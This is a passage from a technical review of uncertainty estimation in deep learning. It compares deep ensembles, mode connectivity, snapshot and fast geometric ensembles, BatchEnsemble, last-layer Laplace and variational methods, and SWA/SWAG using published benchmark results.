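If we treat these divergences as variances, the within-mode variance is between 9% and 40% of the between-mode variance. With five modes, going from one sample per mode to twenty would then cut the variance of the average by between 8% and 27%. That is more than the 2% in the earlier worked example, but these images are very unlike the training data. Some of the spread probably also comes from samples that are less accurate than the original network, which had a test accuracy of about 71%, because the experiments accepted samples with validation accuracy as low as 65%.

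In these experiments, averaging ten samples around each ensemble member improved accuracy and Brier scores over the plain ensemble, although adding members helped more. On ImageNet, local averaging helped less when the individual networks had converged to better solutions, so part of its benefit may come from compensating for incomplete training.

### Paths between modes

*Deep Ensembles* is often cited for the idea that independently trained networks lie in separate valleys of the loss surface. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), for example, describes networks trained from different seeds as sitting at distinct modes separated by high-loss barriers. This is true along straight lines between the networks' weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) evaluated weighted averages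 of the weights of two independently trained copies of VGG-16, an image network. Halfway between the two copies, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

A slightly bent path avoids the barrier. Garipov and colleagues fixed the two networks as endpoints and gave the path one free point θ in the middle. At each step they picked a random position on the path and adjusted θ to lower the loss of the network there. The error along the resulting curve never exceeded 7.0%, about the same as at the endpoints. This is called mode connectivity.

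Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues independently found such paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) by adjusting a chain of intermediate networks to lower their loss. They concluded that solutions are better seen as points in one connected low-loss region than as the bottoms of separate valleys. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) extends the curves to multidimensional low-loss regions.

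The loss stays flat along these paths but the predictions change. Draxler and colleagues found that any two of their ResNet or DenseNet solutions shared at most 70% of their misclassified images. Garipov and colleagues, using a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, paired one endpoint with networks at increasing distances along the curve. Once the second network was 40% of the way along, the pair's averaged prediction was as accurate as the averaged prediction of the two endpoints.

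Averaging 50 networks spaced along the whole curve gave an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the endpoints alone and 21.01% for three independent networks. The curve therefore contains useful variety, but matching the three independent networks took 50 evaluations instead of three.

### Different weights, same function

Distance between weights is a poor guide to difference in predictions because many weight settings compute exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight vector without changing the output. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have hundreds of units. In networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights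 by the same number also preserves the output.

A reordered copy of a network can therefore be far from the original, and separated from it by a barrier, even though it gives the same output for every input. An ensemble of such copies would make exactly the same predictions as one network.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that reordering explains the barriers between independently trained networks: after a suitable reordering of units, loss should stay low along a straight line between two of them. *BUMP* (2026) reports that the first demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual and a particular kind of normalization. Later work extended it to other normalizations, and to transformers by allowing a broader class of symmetries. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for a family of linear networks, in which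 permutations connect otherwise disconnected parts of the minimum. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a way to get straight-line connections without reordering, by fixing some of each unit's weights so that units are no longer interchangeable. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the current view that straight-line connections typically fail on raw weights but often work once symmetries are accounted for.

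This does not imply that deep ensembles have only the diversity of a single mode, because reordering leaves each member's predictions unchanged. If reordering moved all the members into one valley, it would remove the barriers between them, but their predictions would disagree as much as before.

In practice, reordering doesn't eliminate the loss of accuracy from averaging several networks at once. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) reordered the units of five ResNets to match one another, then averaged the networks' weights in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network was 68 percentage points less accurate than the individual networks without reordering, and still 41 points less accurate with it.

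Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, give further reason to distinguish similarity in weights from similarity in predictions. They define the barrier as the highest loss on the straight line between two networks' weights minus the average loss at its two ends, and count the networks as in the same basin when the barrier is near zero. Some simple networks had nearly perpendicular weights and no barrier, while some deeper ones had very similar weights and a barrier. The barrier was still related to predictions, since networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins.

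Whether two networks sit at separate modes depends on the definition of a mode. They can be at different peaks, have a barrier on the line between them, or compute different functions. Different functions require different weights, but otherwise none of these conditions guarantees the others. Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, which is the relevant definition for averaging because the variance and the averaging gain depend only on predictions. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), forcing output layers on a shared network to have perpendicular weights only partly diversified their predictions, and a deep ensemble of the same size had orders of magnitude more prediction variance. Encouraging diversity in the predictions directly gave intermediate results.

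### How much diversity fits in one basin

Lion and colleagues also designed ensembles to stay in one basin. They trained one ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 40 epochs (passes through the data), made five copies, and trained each copy for another 150 epochs with the data in a different order. By epoch 40 the run had settled enough that all the copies ended in the same basin.

In a variant, each copy also learned to imitate the outputs of one member of an ordinary deep ensemble. A deep ensemble trained with the same imitation served as a control.

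| Five networks, CIFAR-100 | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
| One basin, with imitation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |
| Deep ensemble, with imitation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity to nearly match a deep ensemble, though nobody knows how to find it without help from other basins. They point out that imitation barely improved the deep ensemble, so imitation is unlikely to be just a better way of training.

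Judging by the last column, this conclusion seems too strong. Imitation raised the average member's accuracy by 1.8 points but did not increase the gain from averaging, which stayed at about half the deep ensemble's. The single-basin ensemble therefore seems to have caught up because its members became more accurate. The pattern is the same on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small images, where the gains from averaging were 7.49, 4.03, 3.92 and 4.64 points, in the order of the table.

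Half the gain is still a lot for networks in one basin. But these copies separated early and each trained for most of a run, whereas the low-compute methods start from a finished network and stay close to it.

### Snapshot ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, tried to get several modes for the price of one training run. Their method controls the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Within a cycle of B batches, the rate at batch b is

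r = (r0/2)(cos(πb/B) + 1)

With r0 = 0.2, the learning rate starts at 0.2, passes 0.1 halfway through the cycle and falls almost to zero at the end, where the network settles into a solution. The training program saves the weights, immediately raises the rate back to 0.2 and continues from the same weights, so the first large steps move the network out of the solution it has just found. Six cycles of 50 epochs give six saved networks, or snapshots, in the time of one ordinary 300-epoch run. The ensemble averages the output probabilities of the last few snapshots or all of them.

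In the original snapshot ensemble results, a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100 had an error of 19.25% with ordinary training and 17.41% as a snapshot ensemble. Saving weights at regular intervals without restarting the learning rate gave 19.30%, so the improvement depended on the restarts. Six 50-epoch runs from random starts gave 18.38%, because 50 epochs were too few to train such a large network. On ImageNet, a ResNet's error fell from 24.01% to 23.33% with two cycles, but only to 23.96% with three.

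With a smaller DenseNet, a snapshot ensemble did about as well as two independently trained networks. It takes less training but needs more evaluations per prediction. All of these figures are error rates, so they don't show whether the probabilities became better calibrated.

### Do snapshots reach new modes?

Huang and colleagues tested whether snapshots were in different minima by evaluating networks on the straight line in weight space between each snapshot and the last one. Error spiked along most of these lines, which suggests that most snapshots were in a different minimum from the final network. Without restarts, the last few saved networks shared a minimum and their outputs were highly correlated. Lion and colleagues interpret the original results as showing that snapshots from later cycles end up in the same basin. Whether snapshots reach different minima probably depends on the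 restart learning rate. A rate of 0.2 usually gave a better ensemble than 0.1, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher rate produces more varied solutions.

Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues proposed along with their curves, trains a network normally for about 80% of the usual time, then runs short learning-rate cycles of two to four epochs and saves the weights when the learning rate is lowest in each cycle. It is not designed to leave the low-loss region. For a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, successive saved networks were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots. Loss stayed low along the straight lines between successive networks, and was often lower there than at the saved networks, so by the barrier test each network is in the same basin as the next.

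Even so, two networks from one such run gave different labels to 14.57% of test images, nearly three quarters of the 19.97% for two independent networks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all networks in one basin make similar predictions, and it suggests that Gaussian samplers miss much of the variety that further training can find nearby. The independent networks' errors were also correlated. At their accuracy of about 78.5%, unrelated errors would have produced disagreement on 38% of images, almost twice the measured 19.97%.

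With training time equal to three ordinary runs, fast geometric ensembling had an error of 18.21% on CIFAR-100, compared with 18.59% for three independent networks and 18.91% for snapshots. On CIFAR-10, the independent networks had the lowest error at 3.77%, compared with 3.98% for fast geometric ensembling and 4.30% for snapshots. Fast geometric ensembling averaged 18 networks in these comparisons and the independent ensemble only three, so its slightly lower error on CIFAR-100 required six times as many network evaluations.

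In other studies, methods based on a single training run also fell somewhat short of independent runs. Fort and colleagues found less diversity in a cyclical sampling method than in independent runs, and Holodnak and Wollaber found that cyclic ensembles generally had worse Brier scores than deep ensembles on CIFAR-10. However, networks saved during one run may be enough for deciding when to abstain. Rabanser combined the predictions of such networks into an abstention method that matched the best existing methods and took less computation than a deep ensemble.

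### A cheap ensemble inside one network

BatchEnsemble cuts the cost further by training all the members together with mostly shared weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, and member i uses

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where r_i and s_i are vectors belonging to that member and ∘ multiplies matching entries. In effect, each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

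*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a single ResNet-18, dropout and a deep ensemble, all trained on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images in the table are CIFAR-10 test images with severe artificial damage.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log likelihood | ECE | Divergence | Negative log likelihood, corrupted | Divergence, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
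| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | 2.545 | – |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 1.682 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was close to the single network almost everywhere, and its members hardly diverged even on corrupted images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, four members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same label. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach have zero volume in the weight space available to separate networks. This adds little to the measured predictions, which are much better evidence, because the same holds for any ensemble whose members share most of their weights.

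The result may not hold for every network. The original BatchEnsemble experiments got stronger results with wider and deeper networks trained for at least three times as long. Richer adjustments to the shared weights may also help. *LoMETab* (2026) generalizes the BatchEnsemble formula for tabular data, and on three classification datasets its members stayed further apart throughout training than those of an additive ensemble.

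### Disagreement and calibration

In the BatchEnsemble study, methods with more divergence also had better log likelihoods and lower ECE. The single network was overconfident, so lower confidence alone could have improved both scores. On corrupted images, the entropy of the predictions was 0.327 for the single network and 0.593 for the deep ensemble. The comparison includes no single network with a fitted temperature, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of lower confidence.

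More disagreement isn't always better either. Lion and colleagues cite work by Abe and colleagues in which training penalties that encourage diversity made ensembles of large networks worse, because the penalties also pushed members apart on inputs they already classified correctly. Hepburn and colleagues therefore prefer to count how often two networks agree on the same wrong label. That count is more relevant to accuracy but, like every measure based on labels, it ignores the probabilities. If two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, they agree on the label, but averaging them gives a forecast of 0.75. Only comparing forecasts with observed frequencies can show whether 0.75 is closer to the truth.

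## Experiments that sample the last layer or the end of training

Holodnak and Wollaber designed their 2021 experiment around this comparison with outcomes. They scored ensembles with and without extra samples around each member, and most of their samplers changed only the network's last layer. Many later studies also sampled only the last layer because doing so takes very little computation.

### How last-layer sampling works

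The layers before the last one turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix W to get one logit per class. Last-layer sampling keeps the trained φ fixed and draws many versions of W, so each further sample adds only one matrix multiplication. This multiplication is small in Holodnak and Wollaber's networks, where W connects 128 features to ten classes and has only about 1,300 weights.

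Variational inference assumes a Gaussian q(W) and adjusts its means and spreads to maximize

E_q[log p(D | W)] − KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The first term favors weights that fit the training data, and on its own it would shrink the spread to zero. The second term prevents this by penalizing distance from the prior p(W). *BMDS-Net* (2026) follows a typical procedure for a network with over 62 million weights that outlines brain tumors in scans. The network is trained normally, then its final layer is replaced with a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with small spreads. Each further training step draws W = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and adjusts μ and σ.

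A Markov chain doesn't have to assume a Gaussian, but every step needs the likelihood of the whole training set. Holodnak and Wollaber shortened this calculation with a Bayesian coreset, a small weighted subset of the data chosen so that

Σ_n log p(y_n | x_n, W) ≈ Σ_n c_n log p(y_n | x_n, W)

with most of the weights c_n equal to zero and the rest positive. They kept at most 1,500 of 40,000 training images for each member. To choose the images, they first ran variational inference and used its result to judge which images constrain W in similar ways. A poor variational fit could therefore also lead to a poor coreset. They then ran 10,000 warm-up steps, drew 1,000 samples, and kept every hundredth, which left ten samples per member.

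The last-layer Laplace approximation needs no further training:

q(W) = N(W*, (H + λI)⁻¹)

W* is the trained last layer, H is the curvature of the training loss with respect to its weights, and λ is the prior precision, which is large when the prior keeps weights close to zero. Each logit then has a Gaussian distribution with variance v = φᵀSφ, where S is the covariance of that class's weights. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) notes that computing v takes negligible time for a layer with 64 features. The probit approximation turns each mean logit and its variance into a probability without sampling, in effect applying a separate temperature to each class and input.

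Depending on the prior precision λ, the same method can change the network's predictions a lot or hardly at all. In a two-class problem, a training example with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to H, which is almost nothing when p is close to 1. Suppose 40,000 confident examples give a total curvature of 40 along one direction in feature space, and none has any component along a second direction. Two test inputs both have a component of 5 along the first direction, which gives each a logit of 3, but the second input also has a component of 5 along the unused direction. At λ = 1, their logit variances are 0.6 and 25.6, and the approximation changes the network's probability of 0.95 to 0.94 for the first input and 0.71 for the second. At λ = 1,000, both probabilities stay at 0.95.

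### Shared features

All last-layer samples share the same features. If the earlier layers compute the same features for a house number and a truck, every sample of the last-layer weights W gives both pictures the same prediction, so disagreement among samples can't reveal that one picture is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists ignoring uncertainty in the features among the main limitations of last-layer methods. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a variational last layer can express uncertainty only around decision boundaries that are linear in the features.

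Fixing the features φ also rules out separate modes, because the usual classification loss is then convex in W. Retraining the last layer from another random start leads back towards the same solution, so between-mode diversity has to come from different features.

### Holodnak and Wollaber's experiment

Holodnak and Wollaber used CIFAR-10 and the image networks VGG13, ResNet20 and DenseNet40. They built deep ensembles and cyclic ensembles (a variant of snapshot ensembles) of one to sixteen models. They ran every method five times and measured Brier score, accuracy and ECE.

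| Method | How each model is trained | Predictions averaged per model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Up to 50 epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 almost to zero | 1 |
| Constant-rate phase, one point | Up to 40 epochs with a falling rate, then 10 epochs at 0.0001 | 1 |
| Constant-rate phase, ten points | The same, saving the weights after each of the last 10 epochs | 10 |
| Last-layer variational inference | Up to 50 epochs, with a Gaussian over the last layer | Several |
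| Last-layer Markov chain | Variational inference, then a chain on the coreset | 10 |

Adding models lowered the Brier score for every network, both kinds of ensemble and all five methods. Deep ensembles beat cyclic ones mainly because they were more accurate. Accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of models, but in some cases ECE was lowest at about three models and then rose. This can happen when averaging fairly well-calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident.

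Saving ten points from the constant-rate phase gave almost exactly the same results as saving one, but both versions did considerably better than the other methods for deep ensembles of ResNet20 and DenseNet40. The improvement came from the extra phase of training, but without the one-point version as a control, it would have appeared to come from within-mode averaging.

Early stopping may explain why that phase helped. Holodnak and Wollaber stopped a plain run after ten epochs without improvement on held-out images, which could happen while the learning rate was still high. In the other version, a run that met this condition switched immediately to the low constant rate, which gave it a chance to converge.

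The similarity of the ten points is unsurprising given the low learning rate. Ten epochs at a rate of 0.0001 are 12,500 steps, but their learning rates add up to only 1.25, about the same as a dozen steps at the initial rate of 0.1. Holodnak and Wollaber suggest that a larger rate might work better. Results from fast geometric ensembling support this, since its repeated learning-rate cycles found networks that disagreed on many labels without leaving the basin.

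Sampling the last layer, whether by variational inference or by Markov chain, mostly made little difference. The main exceptions were that the Markov chain beat both variational inference and plain training for deep ensembles of ResNet20, and did worse than both for cyclic ensembles of VGG13. Saving a single point after the constant-rate phase did even better for the ResNet20 ensembles, which weakens that result as support for sampling. Part of the chain's advantage there may have come from improving a last layer that early stopping had left undertrained.

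Holodnak and Wollaber interpret the results as evidence that their simple techniques failed to produce enough diversity within each mode, not that exploring modes is useless. That seems right for the saved points. It is harder to judge for the last-layer samples, because comparing final scores can't distinguish samples that are nearly identical from samples that differ in ways that don't help. The experiment also used undamaged test images and no log score, so it could easily have missed an effect on confident mistakes.

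### A Laplace approximation around every member

In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member of ordinary deep ensembles and averaged the resulting predictions with equal weights. They tested this mainly on damaged and unfamiliar images. Jordahn and colleagues included the same approximation in their 2025 comparison. The software for the approximation came with *Laplace Redux* (2021), which argued that Laplace approximations are competitive with other Bayesian methods and usually need much less computation.

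The Laplace approximation added little computation. For five networks and the CIFAR-10 test set, prediction took 4.04 seconds with it and 3.80 seconds without it. Fitting the approximations, including the search for λ, took a one-time 156 seconds. The full matrix H would be impractical for ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, it would have about 4 trillion entries. Eschenhagen and colleagues replaced it with two smaller matrices, one for classes and one for features, which together would have about 5 million entries.

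They also proved a limit on confidence far from the training data. In a network without bias terms whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, multiplying the input by δ also multiplies the features and logits by δ. As δ grows, a plain network's confidence therefore usually approaches 1. But the logit variance grows with δ², so the probability under the probit approximation approaches sigmoid(m/√(πv/8)), where m and v are the mean and variance at δ = 1. For the unusual input in the earlier example, with m = 3 and v = 25.6, confidence never exceeds 0.72. In an ensemble, the limit is the weighted average of the members' limits.

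On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage, such as noise or changed brightness, the Laplace ensemble had the best log likelihood and ECE at every level of severity. Eschenhagen and colleagues also tested whether the methods could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. The table reports this as AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than a random image of another kind. Random ranking would score 50%.

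| Method | Average confidence on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, classrooms | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Single network with Laplace | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.1% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| Deep ensemble with Laplace | 93.8% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

Adding the Laplace approximation to the ensemble raised AUROC by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Going from one Laplace network to five raised it by 1.2 to 2.6 points, so between-mode diversity helped more. On images of house numbers, the Laplace approximation raised AUROC by 1.9 points for a single network but only 0.8 for the ensemble, whose members' disagreement had already lowered confidence on many of those images.

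The advantage mostly disappeared when Eschenhagen and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks on corrupted ImageNet images. Log likelihood, accuracy and Brier score were about the same with and without the Laplace approximation. The approximation improved ECE on severely corrupted images but worsened it on mildly corrupted ones. They suggest that the plain ensemble was already well calibrated on mildly corrupted images, so lowering its confidence made it underconfident.

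### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Part of the difference comes from how Eschenhagen and colleagues set λ. They set aside 2,000 test images and tried up to 100 values of λ, starting from the smallest. For CIFAR-10, they took the first value at which average confidence reached 94%, slightly below the single network's accuracy of 94.8%. They also set a threshold on the Brier score, but found the confidence threshold was enough by itself. This procedure deliberately brings confidence close to accuracy, much as fitting a temperature would. The plain ensemble got no such correction. Holodnak and Wollaber's samplers had no confidence target either, so only the prior and the data determined their spread.

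Another result suggests that much of the gain on damaged images came from lower confidence. A single network with a Laplace approximation had a better log likelihood and ECE on these images than a plain ensemble of ten networks, although the ensemble was slightly more accurate. The single network had no between-mode diversity. It probably did better because the search for λ had corrected its overconfidence, while the ensemble stayed overconfident on images unlike its training data.

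A common temperature probably can't explain all of the improvements, since it changes the ranking of inputs by confidence much less than it changes confidence itself. The improvement of 0.7 to 0.9 AUROC points suggests that the Laplace variance carries some information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Neither study includes the decisive comparison, which would be with a plain ensemble whose temperature was fitted to the same 2,000 images.

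Another difference is that variational inference changes how the network is trained, whereas a Laplace approximation leaves the trained solution in place. Eschenhagen and colleagues give this as a likely reason why an earlier study of variational last layers had poorer results than theirs.

The two studies reach different conclusions, but their results are compatible. Last-layer sampling barely improved Brier scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With a well-chosen spread, it made ensembles less confident on damaged or unfamiliar images, which helps if they are overconfident on those images.

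### Variational and repulsive last layers

Later work has mainly tried to get more out of a single network. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, removed the random draws from variational training. For a training example with true class y, and leaving out an optional noise term, their objective uses

w̄_y·φ − log Σ_k exp(w̄_k·φ + ½ φᵀS_kφ)

where w̄_k and S_k are the mean and covariance of the weights for class k. This is the ordinary log probability of the true class, except that each class in the sum gets a bonus of half its logit variance. Greater uncertainty therefore lowers the objective, while the KL term keeps the covariance from collapsing. A user can train the whole network this way or add the layer to a finished network. Prediction still uses draws, but only of the logits. The uncertainty library *probly* (2026) takes 100 per input.

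In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) put ten separate output layers on one trained network. They applied D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion idea to the outputs, pushing the layers to give different predictions on selected images. The choice of images was critical. Repulsion on the CIFAR-10 training images raised ECE from 0.010 to 0.057 because it forced the predictions to differ where they should have agreed. Repulsion on training images cut into shuffled patches lowered ECE from 0.010 to about 0.006. Repelling the weights instead of the outputs had almost no effect.

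Both studies used the same design of wide ResNet, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Study and method | CIFAR-10 negative log likelihood | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 negative log likelihood | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison: single network | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.941 | 0.107 |
| Harrison: last-layer Laplace | 0.133 | 0.010 | 1.048 | 0.210 |
| Harrison: variational layer, full training | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.913 | 0.040 |
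| Harrison: variational layer, added afterwards | 0.176 | 0.024 | 0.831 | 0.063 |
| Harrison: deep ensemble | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.674 | 0.041 |
| Steger: single network | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.793 | 0.068 |
| Steger: last-layer Laplace | 0.144 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.065 |
| Steger: ten output layers | 0.136 | 0.010 | 0.758 | 0.036 |
| Steger: deep ensemble of five | 0.112 | 0.008 | 0.612 | 0.017 |

In both studies, the Laplace approximation improved log likelihood on CIFAR-10 but worsened it on CIFAR-100. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, it also doubled the ECE on CIFAR-100. The approximation's spread was probably too wide, which made many predictions underconfident. Overconfidence alone can hardly explain an ECE of 0.210 at 80.4% accuracy, because average confidence would have to exceed 100%.

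On CIFAR-10, the best last-layer method in the table achieved 85% of the deep ensemble's improvement in log likelihood in Harrison and colleagues' study and 48% in Steger and colleagues'. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 41% and 19%. The deep ensembles were about 2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the single networks on CIFAR-100, while last-layer methods hardly changed accuracy. ECE alone may not show this difference, since the fully trained variational layer had practically the same ECE as the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 but a much worse log likelihood.

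Last-layer methods look better when labeled data are scarce, which leaves W uncertain. Harrison and colleagues trained film-review classifiers on features from the large language model OPT-175B, using between 10 and 25,000 examples. Their last layers had clearly better log likelihood and ECE than an ordinary classifier when the training set was small. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines the same kind of last layer with small trainable additions to a language model's earlier weights.

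The repulsive layers also did well at recognizing unfamiliar images. When Steger and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet for the repulsion, a CIFAR-100 network separated CIFAR-100 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 82.3% for the deep ensemble. But the comparison favors the repulsive layers, because their training included unlabeled outside images that the deep ensemble never saw. Steger and colleagues warn that repulsion won't help if the chosen images don't cover the inputs the model receives in use. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that repulsive layers had the fastest inference of the approaches he evaluated for embedded hardware.

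### Can the last layer replace separate networks?

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, perpendicular weights did little to diversify the output layers, but penalizing correlations between the layers' internal outputs worked better. On a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, this penalty gave ten output layers about 42% of the prediction variance of ten separate networks. ECE was 0.119 for a single network, 0.090 for the diversified layers and 0.035 for the deep ensemble. However, the diversified layers were worse than the single network at detecting images from the five left-out classes, with an AUROC of 59.1% against 62.3%. On a stronger network, the penalty gave better ECE and detection than perpendicular weights did. Diversity in the last layer therefore seems useful only when the features already contain the relevant distinctions.

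In some applications, adjusting the last layer is enough to fix a specific fault. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) describes models that predict energies and forces. In one dataset, a low-compute method of generating several last layers left these models systematically miscalibrated for certain chemical elements. Further training of only those layers removed the miscalibration.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, make the strongest case for stopping at the last layer. They approximated a network near its trained weights θ* by

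f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

where J(x) contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. They then sampled either all the weights in this formula or only those of the last layer. On nine regression datasets, last-layer sampling had a better average log likelihood on seven, often by less than the variation between runs. For GPT-2, a small language model, the two versions were about equally good at separating correct from incorrect classifications of film reviews, with AUROCs of 82.3% for the last layer and 84.2% for all weights. Last-layer sampling took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used less than a third of the memory.

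Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that sampling all the weights adds little to last-layer sampling when both stay close to one solution. Deep ensembles, whose members learn different features, still performed best on the image tasks where it was feasible to run them. The linear formula also fixes J(x) at its value for the trained network, so the comparison doesn't cover samplers that move the earlier weights far enough to change the features substantially.

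## Experiments that fit a Gaussian around every member

Last-layer samples all share one set of features. SWAG instead varies the weights of every layer, and it estimates the size and direction of the variation from the training run. It builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a way to improve a single network.

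### From a trained network to a Gaussian

SWA starts from a network that has finished, or nearly finished, ordinary training. Training then continues at a constant and fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of settling. After each epoch, the program adds the current weights θ_i to a running mean:

θ_SWA ← (n θ_SWA + θ_i) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of weight settings already in the mean. The result is one ordinary network, so each prediction takes one evaluation. Averaging weights works here because all the settings come from the same basin.

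Izmailov and colleagues argue that ordinary training stops near the edge of the region of good weights, and that the mean of the weights visited at the constant learning rate lies closer to its center. Suppose these weights behave like draws from a Gaussian over P dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each. When P is large, nearly all draws lie about σ√P from the center. The mean of T independent draws lies about σ√(P/T) from it, so averaging 140 draws would bring the network about 12 times closer to the center than a single draw. Weights from successive epochs are not independent, so the actual reduction in distance is smaller.

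The averaged network often fits the training data slightly worse than the ordinary one but does better on new data. On CIFAR-100, SWA raised accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to a slight shift in weight space between the training loss and the test error, which have similar shapes. A point near the center of a low-loss region still has low test error after such a shift, but a point at the edge may not.

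Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, turned SWA into a sampler. Their method, SWAG, also keeps a running mean of each weight's square. Subtracting the square of the mean gives that weight's variance, and these variances form a diagonal covariance Σ_diag. The program also stores the last R deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D, which gives a low-rank covariance DDᵀ/(R − 1). A sample is then

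θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(R − 1))) D z₂

where z₁ contains one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ one per column of D. Both covariances contain the variance of the weights, so SWAG takes half of each.

The low-rank part matters when weights vary together. Suppose a network has two weights, and training visits (1.0, 3.0), (1.2, 2.8) and (1.4, 2.6). The mean is (1.2, 2.8) and each weight has a variance of 0.027. The weights always add up to 4, perhaps because the loss rises steeply when their sum changes. The diagonal Gaussian samples each weight independently, so the sums have a standard deviation of 0.23. The low-rank part moves the two weights in opposite directions by equal amounts, which keeps the sum at 4. SWAG combines the two parts, and the sums of its samples have a standard deviation of 0.16.

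The width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate, since the weights spread further at a higher rate. An existing theory gives the rate at which this spread would match the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that some of its assumptions fail for deep networks and that the resulting rate was about ten times too large to use. They suggest tuning the rate on held-out data, so in practice the width of a SWAG Gaussian is as much a tuned setting as an estimate of the posterior.

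### Moving a member and averaging around it

SWAG changes a network's prediction in two ways. It moves the center from the trained network to the SWA mean, and it averages predictions from samples around that new center. For any score where higher is better, the total effect splits into

[score(SWA) − score(trained network)] + [score(SWAG) − score(SWA)]

The left bracket measures the effect of moving the member, which needs no extra evaluations at prediction time. Only the right bracket measures the effect of within-mode sampling. Comparing SWAG with ordinary networks combines both effects, so sampling can appear useful when the improvement comes from moving the member to a better point.

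Maddox and colleagues' single-network results allow this separation. The table gives negative log likelihoods, where lower is better. SWAG averaged 30 samples, and the column for SWA with a temperature uses one network and fits only the temperature.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | SWA | SWA with a temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 |
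| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
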